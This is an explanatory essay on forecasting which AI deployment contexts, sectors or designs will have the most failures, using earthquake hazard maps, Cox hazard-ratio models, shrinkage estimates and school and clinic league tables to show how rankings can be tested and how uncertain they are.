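# Predicting where AI failures will concentrate rather than when they will happen

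## What it means to predict where failures will fall

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) failures can concern their timing (when the next serious one will happen), their number (how many there will be in a year) or their location (which industries, uses or kinds of system will have more of them than others). A forecaster may do well at one of these and badly at the other two. Predicting location means ranking industries, uses or kinds of system from most to least prone to failure, which can be done without predicting dates or getting the total right.

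### The example of earthquakes

Seismologists have long treated timing, number and location as separate problems. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* (2018), an earthquake prediction must give a date and time, a location and a magnitude, and no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. USGS scientists calculate only the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area over a number of years.

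In 1985, the USGS forecast with 95% confidence that a magnitude 6 earthquake would strike the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, before 1993. Earthquakes of that size had occurred on that stretch about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) recount in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* that an earthquake came in 2004, without detectable precursors. It is still unclear whether this was the predicted earthquake. If it was, the forecast was right about the place but missed the date by more than a decade.

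The number of events and their locations should also be scored separately. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) sets out one test for the total number of earthquakes, one for their distribution in space and one for their magnitudes. Rundle, in *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, made a similar separation for a forecasting contest that ran in California from 2006 to 2010. Each entrant forecast the number of earthquakes in each of 7,682 map cells, and Rundle's method splits each forecast into a total and a set of locations.

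Earthquake forecasts have done better in some tests than in others. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026, preprint) evaluated 27 models that had produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, and compared them with the 597 earthquakes that followed. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with the locations and 95% with the magnitudes. Location was easier to forecast than number, but next-day forecasts have an advantage because aftershocks cluster around an earthquake that has just happened. A ranking of AI risks is more like a forecast that stays fixed for years, and those forecasts did less well. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasts* tested 22 of them against 40 Californian earthquakes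 from 2011 to 2020. Most overestimated the number of earthquakes, and the forecasts did poorly on locations too.

Some earthquake hazard maps have put the danger in the wrong place. The Japanese government's 2010 map showed lower hazard on the Tohoku coast than on the Nankai coast to the south, and implied a less than 0.1% chance of strong shaking at Tohoku within 30 years. In March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck offshore, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. Stein and colleagues trace the error to an assumption that segments of the offshore trench would break one at a time, in earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8, when in fact five broke together. The destructive earthquakes in Wenchuan, China (2008) and Haiti (2010) also occurred on faults that mapmakers had rated as low hazard.

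Part of the problem was that the record was short. Stein and colleagues describe a simulation of Canada's east coast in which large earthquakes are equally likely everywhere. False clusters and gaps disappear only after roughly 8,000 to 11,000 years of simulated record, so a ranking of stretches of that coast based on a century of data would reflect chance. Herrero-Barbero (2026), in *Dependence of seismic hazard assessment on the observation time interval*, drew samples from a million-year synthetic catalogue for southeastern Spain, each as long as the real record, which covers almost 1,000 years. Estimates of the average time between episodes of shaking varied by 11% to 21% for weak shaking and by 25% to 58% for very strong shaking, because estimates for rarer events depend more on which period the sample covers.

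Small events are also an uncertain guide to large ones. According to Stein and colleagues, past small earthquakes are a good guide to where future small ones will occur, but inside continents they can mislead about where large ones will occur, because many may be aftershocks of an earthquake centuries ago. Similarly, the AI systems with the most minor faults may not be the ones most likely to fail disastrously.

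Other seismologists reject much of this criticism. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) argued in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* that the critics had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake. Stein and colleagues concede that one worldwide comparison they rely on is biased against the maps because it considers only places where large earthquakes happened. For the same reason, a fair check of any ranking has to include the entries where nothing went wrong.

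### What to count

A failure occurs when an AI system, or the people and procedures around it, does not do what was needed, whether or not harm follows. An incident is a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Many failures never become incidents because they hurt nobody or nobody records them.

What counts as an incident is disputed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, accepts near misses, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act (in its term "serious incident") require harm to have happened. The paper also lists as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. That choice alone can determine where a sector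 ranks. If one chatbot repeats the same error to 5,000 customers, its sector may come first when each repetition is counted separately, but close to last when they are counted as one incident.

Failure counts also need to be divided by exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or decisions made. The result is the failure rate. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A plain count of deaths would show less improvement if people now fly more.

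Severity is how much harm a failure does once it happens. Multiplying the three quantities gives the expected loss:

expected loss = exposure × failure rate × average severity

The following invented figures illustrate these measures for two deployment contexts. A deployment context is the combination of task, users, sector and safeguards in which people use a system.

| | Shop chatbot | Hospital dose checker |
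|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses per year) | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures per year | 2,000 | 100 |
| Failure rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Average severity | $50 | $500 |
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per use | $0.10 | $2.50 |

Either system can correctly be called worse, depending on the measure. The chatbot has more failures and a higher expected loss per year, while the dose checker has a higher failure rate and a much higher expected loss per use. An insurer covering both businesses for a year would want to know the annual loss, while a patient would care about the risk in a single use.

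The annual loss is also the least stable of these figures. If one of the dose checker's 100 failures leads to a death and costs $5 million, average severity rises from $500 to about $50,500 and the annual loss passes $5 million. The dose checker's loss is then far higher than the chatbot's, although its failure rate has not changed. When a few rare events cause most of the total harm, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail, a year without such an event gives a poor estimate of expected loss.

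A change of measure has reversed a real hazard ranking in the same way. On the USGS map of 1982, the hazard in the New Madrid zone of the central United States was about a third of that along the San Andreas fault. On the 1996 map it was higher than the San Andreas hazard. Stein and colleagues attribute the change largely to a new definition. If shaking above some level occurs on average every T years, the probability of at least one such episode in t years is

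p = 1 − exp(−t/T)

The older map showed the level of shaking that each place had a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, which corresponds to a T of about 475 years. The newer one used a 2% chance, or about 2,475 years. Longer periods include rarer earthquakes, and these raised the New Madrid figure most. Stein and colleagues think the result vastly overstates the danger there, since California is 30 to 100 times more seismically active.

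### Getting the order right and getting the numbers right

Statisticians judge probability forecasts partly by their calibration, which is how well the probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives cases a 10% chance of failure, about one in ten of them fails. Discrimination is how well a forecast ranks riskier cases above safer ones, whatever numbers it attaches to them.

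Four invented forecasts show how far apart the two can be. Each row stands for an equally large group of identical systems.

| System | Forecast chance of failure within a year | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 4% |
| C | 20% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 1% |

Every probability is five to ten times too high, but the forecast ranks all four systems correctly. It puts the riskier system first in all six possible pairs, where random ordering would average three. A second forecaster who gave every system a 3.75% chance would get the total exactly right, since 3.75% is the average of the four observed shares, but would not help tell A from D.

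One common criterion for earthquake hazard maps is that shaking should exceed the mapped level at a specified fraction of sites. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015), in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance*, point out that a map can meet this criterion and still perform badly. A map can also overstate shaking and still rank places correctly, if it does so by the same proportion everywhere, and that may be good enough for anyone who only wants the ranking. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found that models from several countries seemed to forecast more shaking than historical reports record. They traced much of the gap to the equations used to convert between the ground acceleration or velocity that the models forecast and the written descriptions of shaking in the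 reports.

If twice as many people report AI failures in every sector, the totals double but the ranking of sectors stays the same. Health care can move up the ranking if reporting doubles only there, even when its systems behave no differently than before.

Ranking systems correctly by failure rate does not necessarily rank them correctly by expected loss. In the example of the chatbot and the dose checker, exposure multiplied by severity is $50 million for the chatbot and $10 million for the dose checker. The dose checker therefore has the larger expected annual loss only if it fails more than five times as often per use. Comparing the losses requires knowing roughly how many times more often it fails, so comparative measures such as the hazard ratio (how many times likelier one system is than another to fail at a given moment) are more informative than a ranking alone.

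### Sectors, contexts and designs

People who rank AI risk may rank sectors (health care versus retail), deployment contexts (dose checking by hospital pharmacists versus appointment booking by patients) or system designs (a model that acts alone versus one that must ask a person before acting). They cannot infer a ranking of one from a ranking of another.

A sector's failure rate is an average over its contexts, weighted by exposure. Health care could rank below retail because most of its AI use is appointment booking, which rarely fails, even if dose checking, a small share of that use, fails more often than anything in retail. An inspector who relied on the sector ranking would then look in the wrong place. The average also changes when the mix of uses changes, even if no system gets better or worse.

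Overall failure rates can make the better of two AI designs look worse. Suppose that design X fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while design Y fails on 2% of easy tasks and 12% of hard ones. X is better at both. But if companies trust X with the difficult work, so that 90% of its tasks are hard, its overall failure rate is 9.1%. If 90% of Y's tasks are easy, its overall rate is 3%. Records that do not separate easy tasks from hard ones would therefore show X failing about three times as often as Y. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Evaluators can avoid it by comparing designs on the same tasks or by using records detailed enough to adjust for the difference in tasks.

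### Testing a ranking on the next period

A ranking based on past failures will fit those failures, so the fit proves little about whether it can predict new ones. To test that, researchers fix the ranking, wait for the next period's failures, and calculate the share of pairs in which the higher-ranked entry turned out worse. The definition of failure and the measure of exposure must stay the same in both periods, and entries with no failures must be included.

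The score also needs a baseline. Stein and colleagues want seismologists to compare hazard maps with simple alternatives, including one that assumes uniform hazard across a region. The AI equivalent is an equal failure rate everywhere. The busiest sectors would still have the most failures under that assumption, so a ranking by count that does no better than a list of sectors by size doesn't show where AI is dangerous.

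Seismologists have been making earthquake hazard maps for about 50 years, but Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024) notes that little is known about how well the maps forecast shaking, because large damaging earthquakes are infrequent in any one area. Minor AI failures are common enough to test forecasts much sooner, though disasters may not be. AI systems also change faster than geological faults do. If developers replace a model between the forecast and the test, a low score may mean that the forecast's ranking was poor or that it described a system no longer in use. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, with most work so far on general patterns and causes, and leave open which forecasting methods from other fields would suit it.

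## Why an order of risk can be known without a timetable

An engineer may be able to tell which of two AI systems is likely to fail first without knowing when either will fail. The explanation comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse or a machine's breakdown.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a system fails in the next short interval, given that it has not failed so far, divided by the length of that interval. Suppose 1,000 systems start running at the same time, 900 have failed by the end of week ten, and another 10 fail in week eleven. Week eleven's failures are 1% of the original systems, but the hazard rate that week is about 10% per week because only 100 systems were still running.

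A failure rate averages over all the exposure in a record, whereas the hazard rate, h(t), can change from one moment to the next. Together, the hazard rates up to time t determine the chance of getting that far without a failure:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Time can mean days in service or steps in a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured it by how long a human would need for the task. Ord proposed that an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks, has a constant hazard rate on that scale and therefore a half-life. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

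### Cox's model

The British statistician David Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, split the hazard rate into two factors:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)

The baseline, h₀(t), carries the timing. It can rise, fall or jump in any pattern. The other factor depends on x, a feature of the system, and on β, the strength of that feature's effect. For example, x might be 1 for an agent that acts alone and 0 for one that must ask a person first. At any moment, the ratio of the first agent's hazard to the second's is

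h₀(t) · exp(β) / h₀(t) = exp(β)

If β is 1.1, the agent that acts alone is about three times as likely to fail at any given time as the other. This ratio is called the hazard ratio, and the model's central assumption, proportional hazards, is that it stays the same over time.

If t is the calendar date, the baseline includes anything that raises every system's hazard in the same proportion, such as a wave of hostile users. Such a wave doesn't change the ratio between two systems' hazards, so we can know the ratio without predicting the wave.

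### How the timing drops out

Cox wanted to estimate β without knowing anything about the baseline. A period with no failures can't help, because the baseline might have been zero throughout it. So Cox took the moments of failure as given and asked, for each one, how likely it was that the system that failed would be the one to fail, rather than one of the others still running.

Take four invented agents. P and Q act alone, R and S must ask first, and ψ stands for the unknown hazard ratio, exp(β). P fails first. At that moment the hazards of P and Q are each ψh₀, and those of R and S are each h₀, so the chance that the failure would be P's was

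ψh₀ / (ψh₀ + ψh₀ + h₀ + h₀) = ψ / (2ψ + 2)

The baseline appears in every term and cancels. The later failures work in the same way, with fewer agents left each time.

| Agent that fails | Agents still running just before | Chance that it would be this one |
|---|---|---|
| P | P, Q, R, S | ψ / (2ψ + 2) |
| R | Q, R, S | 1 / (ψ + 2) |
| Q | Q, S | ψ / (ψ + 1) |

Multiplying the three chances gives what statisticians now call the partial likelihood. The best estimate of ψ is the value that makes this product largest, here about 2.56. The estimate would be the same whether the failures came on three consecutive days or a decade apart, because the calculation uses only their order. S never has to fail, and it counts among the agents still running for as long as anyone observes it.

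Four agents are far too few to establish the ratio. This order of failures has a probability of 5.7% if the ratio is 2.56, and 4.2% if the two kinds of agent are equally risky.

Cox's example compared 21 leukemia patients who took a drug with 21 who did not. The untreated patients relapsed at an estimated 5.2 times the rate of the treated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.2 to 13.5. When Cox instead assumed a constant baseline, the interval ran from about 2.3 to 11.4, so leaving the baseline free made the estimate only a little less precise.

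Researchers have begun to use models of this kind on AI agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed agents built on large language models for up to 20 steps and gave each step its own baseline.

### The chance of failing first

Suppose system A's hazard is always three times system B's hazard, h, and the two fail independently. When the first failure comes, the chance that it is A's is 3h / (3h + h), or 3/4, whatever the value of h at that moment.

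The full calculation adds up the chances over every possible moment. If S(t) is the chance that B is still running at time t, the chance for A is S(t)³. A fails at time t while B is still running with probability density 3h(t) · S(t)³ · S(t). Substituting u = S(t) removes both the hazard and the time:

P(A fails first) = ∫₀¹ 3u³ du = 3/4

The same steps give a probability of ψ / (1 + ψ) for any hazard ratio ψ, as Thompson and Reid (2021) show in *The hazard ratio is interpretable as an odds or a probability*. A ratio of 1.5 gives 60%, and a ratio of 10 gives 91%.

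This result limits how well any ranking can score. If each system fails once, even someone who knew that A's hazard was three times B's would correctly predict which fails first in only three pairs out of four. Deployment contexts with many failures are easier to rank because chance averages out. If A and B were two such contexts with equal exposure, about three quarters of their combined failures would occur in A.

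If the hazard ratio is three, system A is more likely to fail than system B over any period, but not three times as likely. If B has a 1% chance of failing within a year, A's chance is 1 − 0.99³, or almost 3%. If B's chance is 50%, A's is 87.5%, which is less than twice as high.

Without the baseline, the Cox model is extremely difficult to use for predicting survival times, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Cox regression model*. The baseline also affects how many failures a safeguard prevents. In a hypothetical medical trial that Dumas and Stensrud (2025) describe in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, a treatment halves the hazard in both groups of patients. Five-year survival rises by 5.8 percentage points in the healthier group and by 14.9 points in the other. A safeguard that halved the hazard of every AI system would likewise prevent more failures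 where the baseline was higher, at least while failures remained fairly uncommon.

### When hazards cross

Some systems fail early and others fail late. Suppose design A has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a task, while design B has a 10% chance of failing at the start, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, and then a 0.2% chance at each step. The chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ for A and 0.9 × 0.998ⁿ for B.

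| Steps in the task | Design A succeeds | Design B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 89% |
| 13 | 88% | 88% |
| 50 | 61% | 81% |

B is more likely to fail at the start, but from step one onwards A is five times as likely as B to fail at each step. After about 13 steps, A's total chance of having failed overtakes B's. A is therefore the better choice for a company whose tasks are shorter than that, and B is better for one whose tasks are longer.

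Fitting Cox's model to such data would hide the problem. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, explain that when the true hazard ratio changes, the model estimates a weighted average that depends on how long researchers follow their subjects. A tester who stopped every run at step 5 could therefore rank the designs in the opposite order from one who stopped at step 50.

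In medicine, the order of risk between two groups can reverse over time. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, cite a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients on the waiting list for a kidney. Compared with patients still waiting, transplant recipients died at 2.8 times the rate in the first weeks after the transplant, but at 0.3 times the rate after a year or more.

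A ratio can also appear to change when no individual's risk has changed. In a hypothetical trial by Bartlett and colleagues, a treatment always halves the hazard, but half the patients have an undetected trait that makes them five times as likely to die. Patients with the trait die sooner without treatment, so they come to make up a smaller share of the untreated survivors than of the treated survivors. The ratio for the whole group therefore drifts from 0.5 to about 0.73 before returning to 0.5. The same could happen with AI if companies withdrew each system after its first serious failure, because the worse design would lose its most dangerous deployments sooner.

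Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Dumas and Stensrud argue that hazards are rarely proportional, even when a treatment works equally well in every subgroup. Abrahamowicz and colleagues ran simulations and found large distortions only when a hidden trait multiplied the hazard at least 15-fold. When the trait multiplied the hazard tenfold and fewer than 15% of participants had events, the distortion never exceeded 18% in any year. These results suggest that distortion is a smaller concern for rare AI harms than for agents that fail at a large share of their tasks.

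Data that mix different tasks also make it hard to tell whether the hazards of AI systems and people cross. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton in which the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and falls faster for humans than for leading models. Taken at face value, Hamilton's curves imply that a model's hazard relative to a human's grows by a factor of roughly 3 to 11 between minute 1 and minute 100. But the long and short tasks in such data are different tasks. Zhao proves that the curve can fall even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising, because the hardest tasks tend to fail early and leave the easier ones.

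### When versions and uses change

A new model version preserves the ranking if it cuts every hazard by the same proportion, but it may cut them unequally when systems fail for different reasons. Suppose a legal research tool fails in 3% of uses, always by inventing a citation, and a booking assistant fails in 1%, always by misreading a date. An update that prevents 80% of invented citations but no misread dates would reduce the legal tool's rate to 0.6%, below the booking assistant's 1%, and so reverse their order.

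Cox raised a similar problem about industrial tests that put components under extra stress to make them fail sooner. Results at two levels of stress have a stable relationship only if components fail by the same physical process at both, and Cox thought that likely only when a single kind of failure predominates. AI systems can fail in several ways, such as inventing facts, misusing software, misunderstanding instructions or obeying a malicious document, so a ratio from one setting may not hold in another.

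A change of use can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chains but 573 of 800 runs of the long ones, so its failure rate on identical steps rose from 13% to 28%. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the model's instructions.

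The increase was also uneven. In a repeat with the model's recommended settings, the first six steps were about equally reliable in both chains. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued. The hazard ratio between the two chains rose from about 1 to about 7 within a single task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the early steps of longer chains, but Zhao tested it at different lengths. The experiments don't show whether longer tasks would change the order of the two models.

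### When systems fail together

The calculation that gave 3/4 assumed that A and B fail independently. Cox defines two components as independent if the failure of one leaves the other's hazard unchanged. Two services that run on the same model may not be independent, because a fault in the model can stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose service A fails on 3% of days and service B on 1%. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in nine years. Now suppose both services use the same model, B fails only when the model fails, and A always fails when the model fails. Both then fail on the same day about once every 100 days, although A still fails three times as often as B. The chance that A fails first also changes, to two thirds. In the other third of cases they fail on the same day, so B never fails first.

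The ratio of 3 is correct in both cases, but it does not measure how bad the worst day will be. The severity of that day matters most to anyone who must deal with all the failures at once, such as an insurer with many customers who rely on one model.

Some evidence suggests that AI failures cluster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agents attempt the same task several times. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. If many copies of an agent face the same difficult task, they are therefore likely to fail together. The figures don't measure how often a shared fault affects different sectors on the same day.

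### The remaining assumption about time

Cox's model requires the ratio of A's risk to B's to stay constant, but a correct order only requires it to stay above one. A ratio of 3 can fall by almost two thirds before the order changes, while a ratio of 1.2 can fall by less than a sixth. Large differences are therefore safer to rely on than small ones, even when researchers have measured both precisely.

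Past data can test whether a ratio has been stable, though often only weakly. Cox tested whether the ratio in the leukemia trial rose or fell steadily over time and found no sign that it did. But the trial had so few patients that the confidence interval included a ratio that quadrupled over ten weeks and one that fell by 70%.

Bartlett and colleagues, like Dumas and Stensrud, suggest comparing the chances of survival to a stated date instead. For AI, that might mean the share of systems that complete 50 steps or run for a year without a serious failure. This comparison describes past results correctly even if the hazards cross, but it can be used to rank next year's systems only if the order carries over to new versions and uses.

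A company can rank its AI systems by risk for the coming year without forecasting when they will fail. But the ranking still involves a claim about time, because the company has to forecast that the riskier systems will stay riskier until the year is over.

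## How much data a ranking needs

Companies and regulators have to estimate failure rates from records, and when the records are short, chance alone can put two contexts in the wrong order. The amount of data they need depends on how far apart the true rates are, how many contexts they compare, and how much of the harm comes from rare events.

### Twelve incidents against six

Suppose AI hiring tools had 12 incidents last year and AI tutoring tools had 6, with equal exposure. If their true rates were the same, each of the 18 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either context, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that hiring would get 12 or more is the number of ways to pick 12 to 18 incidents out of 18, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

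[C(18,12) + C(18,13) + … + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ = 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.119

Tutoring could equally have come out ahead by chance, so the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 0.24. Statisticians call this a two-sided p-value and conventionally require it to be below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes the one-sided version of this test as a way to rank political parties from a poll. If exposures differ, the coin is no longer fair, because a context with three quarters of the exposure should get about three quarters of the incidents if the failure rates are equal.

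The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of hiring's incident rate to tutoring's runs from about 0.7 to 6.5, so hiring could be a little safer than tutoring or more than six times as dangerous. The p-value of 0.24 therefore doesn't show that the two contexts are equally dangerous. An inspector who began with no view about how the incidents would divide should now think it 92% likely that hiring is the riskier context. The inspector has enough evidence to visit hiring first, but not enough to publish the ranking as fact.

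The number of incidents needed rises steeply as the true rates get closer. The figures below assume equal exposure and two contexts.

| How many times higher the riskier context's true rate is | Total incidents needed for an 80% chance of p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 30 |
| 2 | about 70 |
| 1.5 | about 200 |
| 1.2 | about 950 |

With only 18 incidents, the test would detect a true ratio of 2 about 23% of the time.

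These figures also assume that incidents are independent. If every faulty software update caused three incidents, the 18 incidents would amount to six separate events, split four to two, and the p-value would rise to 0.69.

Comparing many contexts creates more chances for error. Twenty contexts make 190 pairs. If all 20 had the same true rate, testing each pair at the 5% level could still produce nine or ten false differences on average.

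### Why the worst entries tend to improve

The top of a ranking includes both dangerous contexts and contexts that had unusually many incidents by chance. Imagine 1,000 contexts that all have the same true rate of four incidents a year. By chance, about 51 of them will have eight or more incidents in the first year, averaging 8.7. In the second year, those 51 will average about four. If a regulator imposed a safeguard on them between the two years, the safeguard would appear to cut incidents by more than half even if it had no effect.

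Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is a familiar problem in road safety. According to a Federal Highway Administration report, highway agencies generally choose sites for safety work because many accidents have happened there. These sites would probably have fewer accidents in the next period even without the work, so a simple before-and-after comparison is likely to overstate its benefit.

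Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, describe a method that corrects this bias and gives more precise estimates than two or three years of accident history alone. It combines a site's own record with what engineers know about similar sites. This moves the site's estimate towards the group average, an adjustment called shrinkage that is large when the site has little data and very small when it has a lot.

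### A worked example of shrinkage

The usual version for counts assumes that each context's incident count follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent events produce at a steady rate. It also assumes that the true rates vary between contexts according to a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right.

Suppose that, across AI contexts in general, the gamma distribution has a shape of 4 and a rate of 2 per million uses. The average context then has 4/2 = 2 incidents per million uses, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 1. After a context has had x incidents in n million uses, the best estimate of its true rate is

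(4 + x) / (2 + n)

In effect, the formula adds an imaginary four incidents and two million uses to each context's record. The example below applies it to two invented contexts.

| | Pharmacy advice | Travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| Incidents | 3 | 40 |
| Raw rate per million uses | 6 | 4 |
| Shrunk rate per million uses | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Travel booking has a higher shrunk rate than pharmacy advice, despite its lower raw rate. Pharmacy advice's three incidents are weak evidence of an unusual rate, since an average context would have three or more in half a million uses about 8% of the time. Travel booking's 40 incidents are much stronger evidence, since an average context would have 40 or more in ten million uses less than 0.01% of the time.

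The new order is still uncertain. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 78% probability that travel booking really is the riskier of the two.

Actuaries developed the same idea as credibility theory, which they use to combine a policyholder's own claims with the average for similar customers. The version most relevant here grew out of a 1967 paper by Bühlmann, according to *Greatest Accuracy Credibility*, although some of the ideas are older. The estimate is

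Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average, where Z = n / (n + K)

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines K as the variance that chance produces within a typical record, divided by the variance of the true rates. In the example, these variances are 2 and 1, so K is two million uses. Pharmacy advice's own record gets a weight of 0.5/2.5, or 20%, and travel booking's gets 10/12, or 83%. These weights again give 2.8 and 3.7.

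The order reverses only if K, which analysts have to estimate from data or choose by judgment, is above about 0.56 million uses. If true rates varied more widely, with a standard deviation above 1.9 instead of 1, pharmacy advice would still rank first because an extreme rate would be less surprising.

The estimates also depend on how analysts group contexts. If medical contexts average five incidents per million uses, it makes more sense to shrink the estimate for pharmacy advice towards five than towards two. It would then be 5.2, well above the estimate for travel booking. Shrinkage can therefore hide a dangerous context if analysts group it with safer ones.

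A context with no record gets the group average, which puts it in the middle of the ranking. An inspector might overlook it there, although nobody has evidence that it is safe.

### League tables of clinics and schools

These problems appear in British league tables. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, studied 52 clinics that carried out 25,730 treatments in a year, of which 14.5% led to a live birth. They drew a plausible true success rate for each clinic from a distribution centered on its observed rate, ranked the 52 draws, and repeated this 10,000 times. They used the middle 95% of each clinic's simulated ranks as the interval for its rank.

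Eighteen of the clinics had success rates significantly above or below the national average, but Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter. The clinic they placed in the bottom quarter was King's College Hospital, which had 1,453 treatments and ranked fifth from last. They could not be sure that the four clinics ranked below it belonged there too. Southmead General Hospital ranked sixth from the top with 82 treatments, but they could not be sure that it belonged even in the top half.

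Ranks in the middle of the table were uncertain even with a large record. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments and roughly 185 live births, but the interval for its rank ran from 15th to 36th. Newham General, with 68 treatments, could have ranked anywhere from third from the bottom to third from the top, according to a commentary published with the study.

Ranks also moved a lot from one year to the next. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places after a drop in its success rate small enough to be due to chance. The two years' rankings still had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* covered fewer units and rarer events, and found that the ranks of its nine hospital units fluctuated substantially over six years.

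School league tables have a different problem. In *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, Leckie and Goldstein (2009) point out that parents choosing a secondary school in England see the results of pupils who have just left, but care about results about seven years later. The study covered 266 schools, with a median of 190 pupils per year group, and adjusted for pupils' earlier test scores and backgrounds.

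These schools had plenty of data. On the study's figures, K is only about nine pupils, so a typical school's own results get a weight of about 96%. Leckie and Goldstein could tell apart 62.7% of all pairs of schools for the pupils who had just finished, but only 2.1% when they predicted results seven years ahead.

The drop came from real change in the schools. The correlation (ρ) between schools' underlying performance in 2007 and in earlier years fell from 0.89 at a gap of one year to 0.64 at five. To predict a later year, Leckie and Goldstein multiply each school's shrunk estimate by ρ, and the forecast used the five-year figure. Even with unlimited pupils, 59% of the variation between schools (1 − ρ²) would stay unpredictable.

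More past data can help correct a ranking that chance has distorted, but it cannot make up for changes in the systems being ranked. When those systems have changed, an analyst needs more recent data.

The 2.1% figure understates the forecast's accuracy because it counts only pairs that differ with high confidence. Leckie and Goldstein checked the 2002 results against those of 2007 and found that the older results correctly identified 70% of the pairs that differed significantly in 2007. A parent or an inspector who has to choose between schools can still benefit from such a ranking.

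*Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2013) describes a study of 66 London schools in which schools' effects on mathematics and English results had a correlation of only about 0.1. Parents could therefore learn little about either subject from an overall ranking. An AI ranking that combines several kinds of failure, such as privacy breaches and wrong medical advice, could mislead in the same way.

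### Confidence sets for ranks

A statistician can give each context the set of ranks that the data do not rule out, instead of a single rank. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build these sets by comparing pairs of entries. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between a given entry and each of the others, and make the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to be right at once. They then count how many entries are clearly higher and how many are clearly lower. If 3 out of 20 are clearly higher and 5 are clearly lower, the set contains ranks 4 to 15.

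For incident counts, the coin-toss test can replace the intervals. The table below applies it to five invented contexts with equal exposure. Five contexts give 20 one-sided comparisons, so each needs a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to keep the chance of any false claim below 5%.

| Context | Incidents | Possible ranks (1 = most incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 60 | 1 |
| Tutoring | 24 | 2 to 4 |
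| Hiring | 20 | 2 to 4 |
| Travel booking | 17 | 2 to 4 |
| Meeting scheduling | 3 | 5 |

The data settle the top and bottom ranks but don't reliably order the three in between. This is common because most entries in a typical ranking have similar, middling rates. If 50 true rates follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and the second highest is about eight times the gap between the two in the middle. An entry at the top also has competitors only below it.

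Mogstad and colleagues found this pattern in reading scores from an international test of school pupils. With 95% confidence, they could narrow 36 countries to seven that might be in the top three and five that might be in the bottom three. They had similar success with the 50 most populous local areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poorer families do as adults. San Francisco was among the top two and Charlotte among the bottom three.

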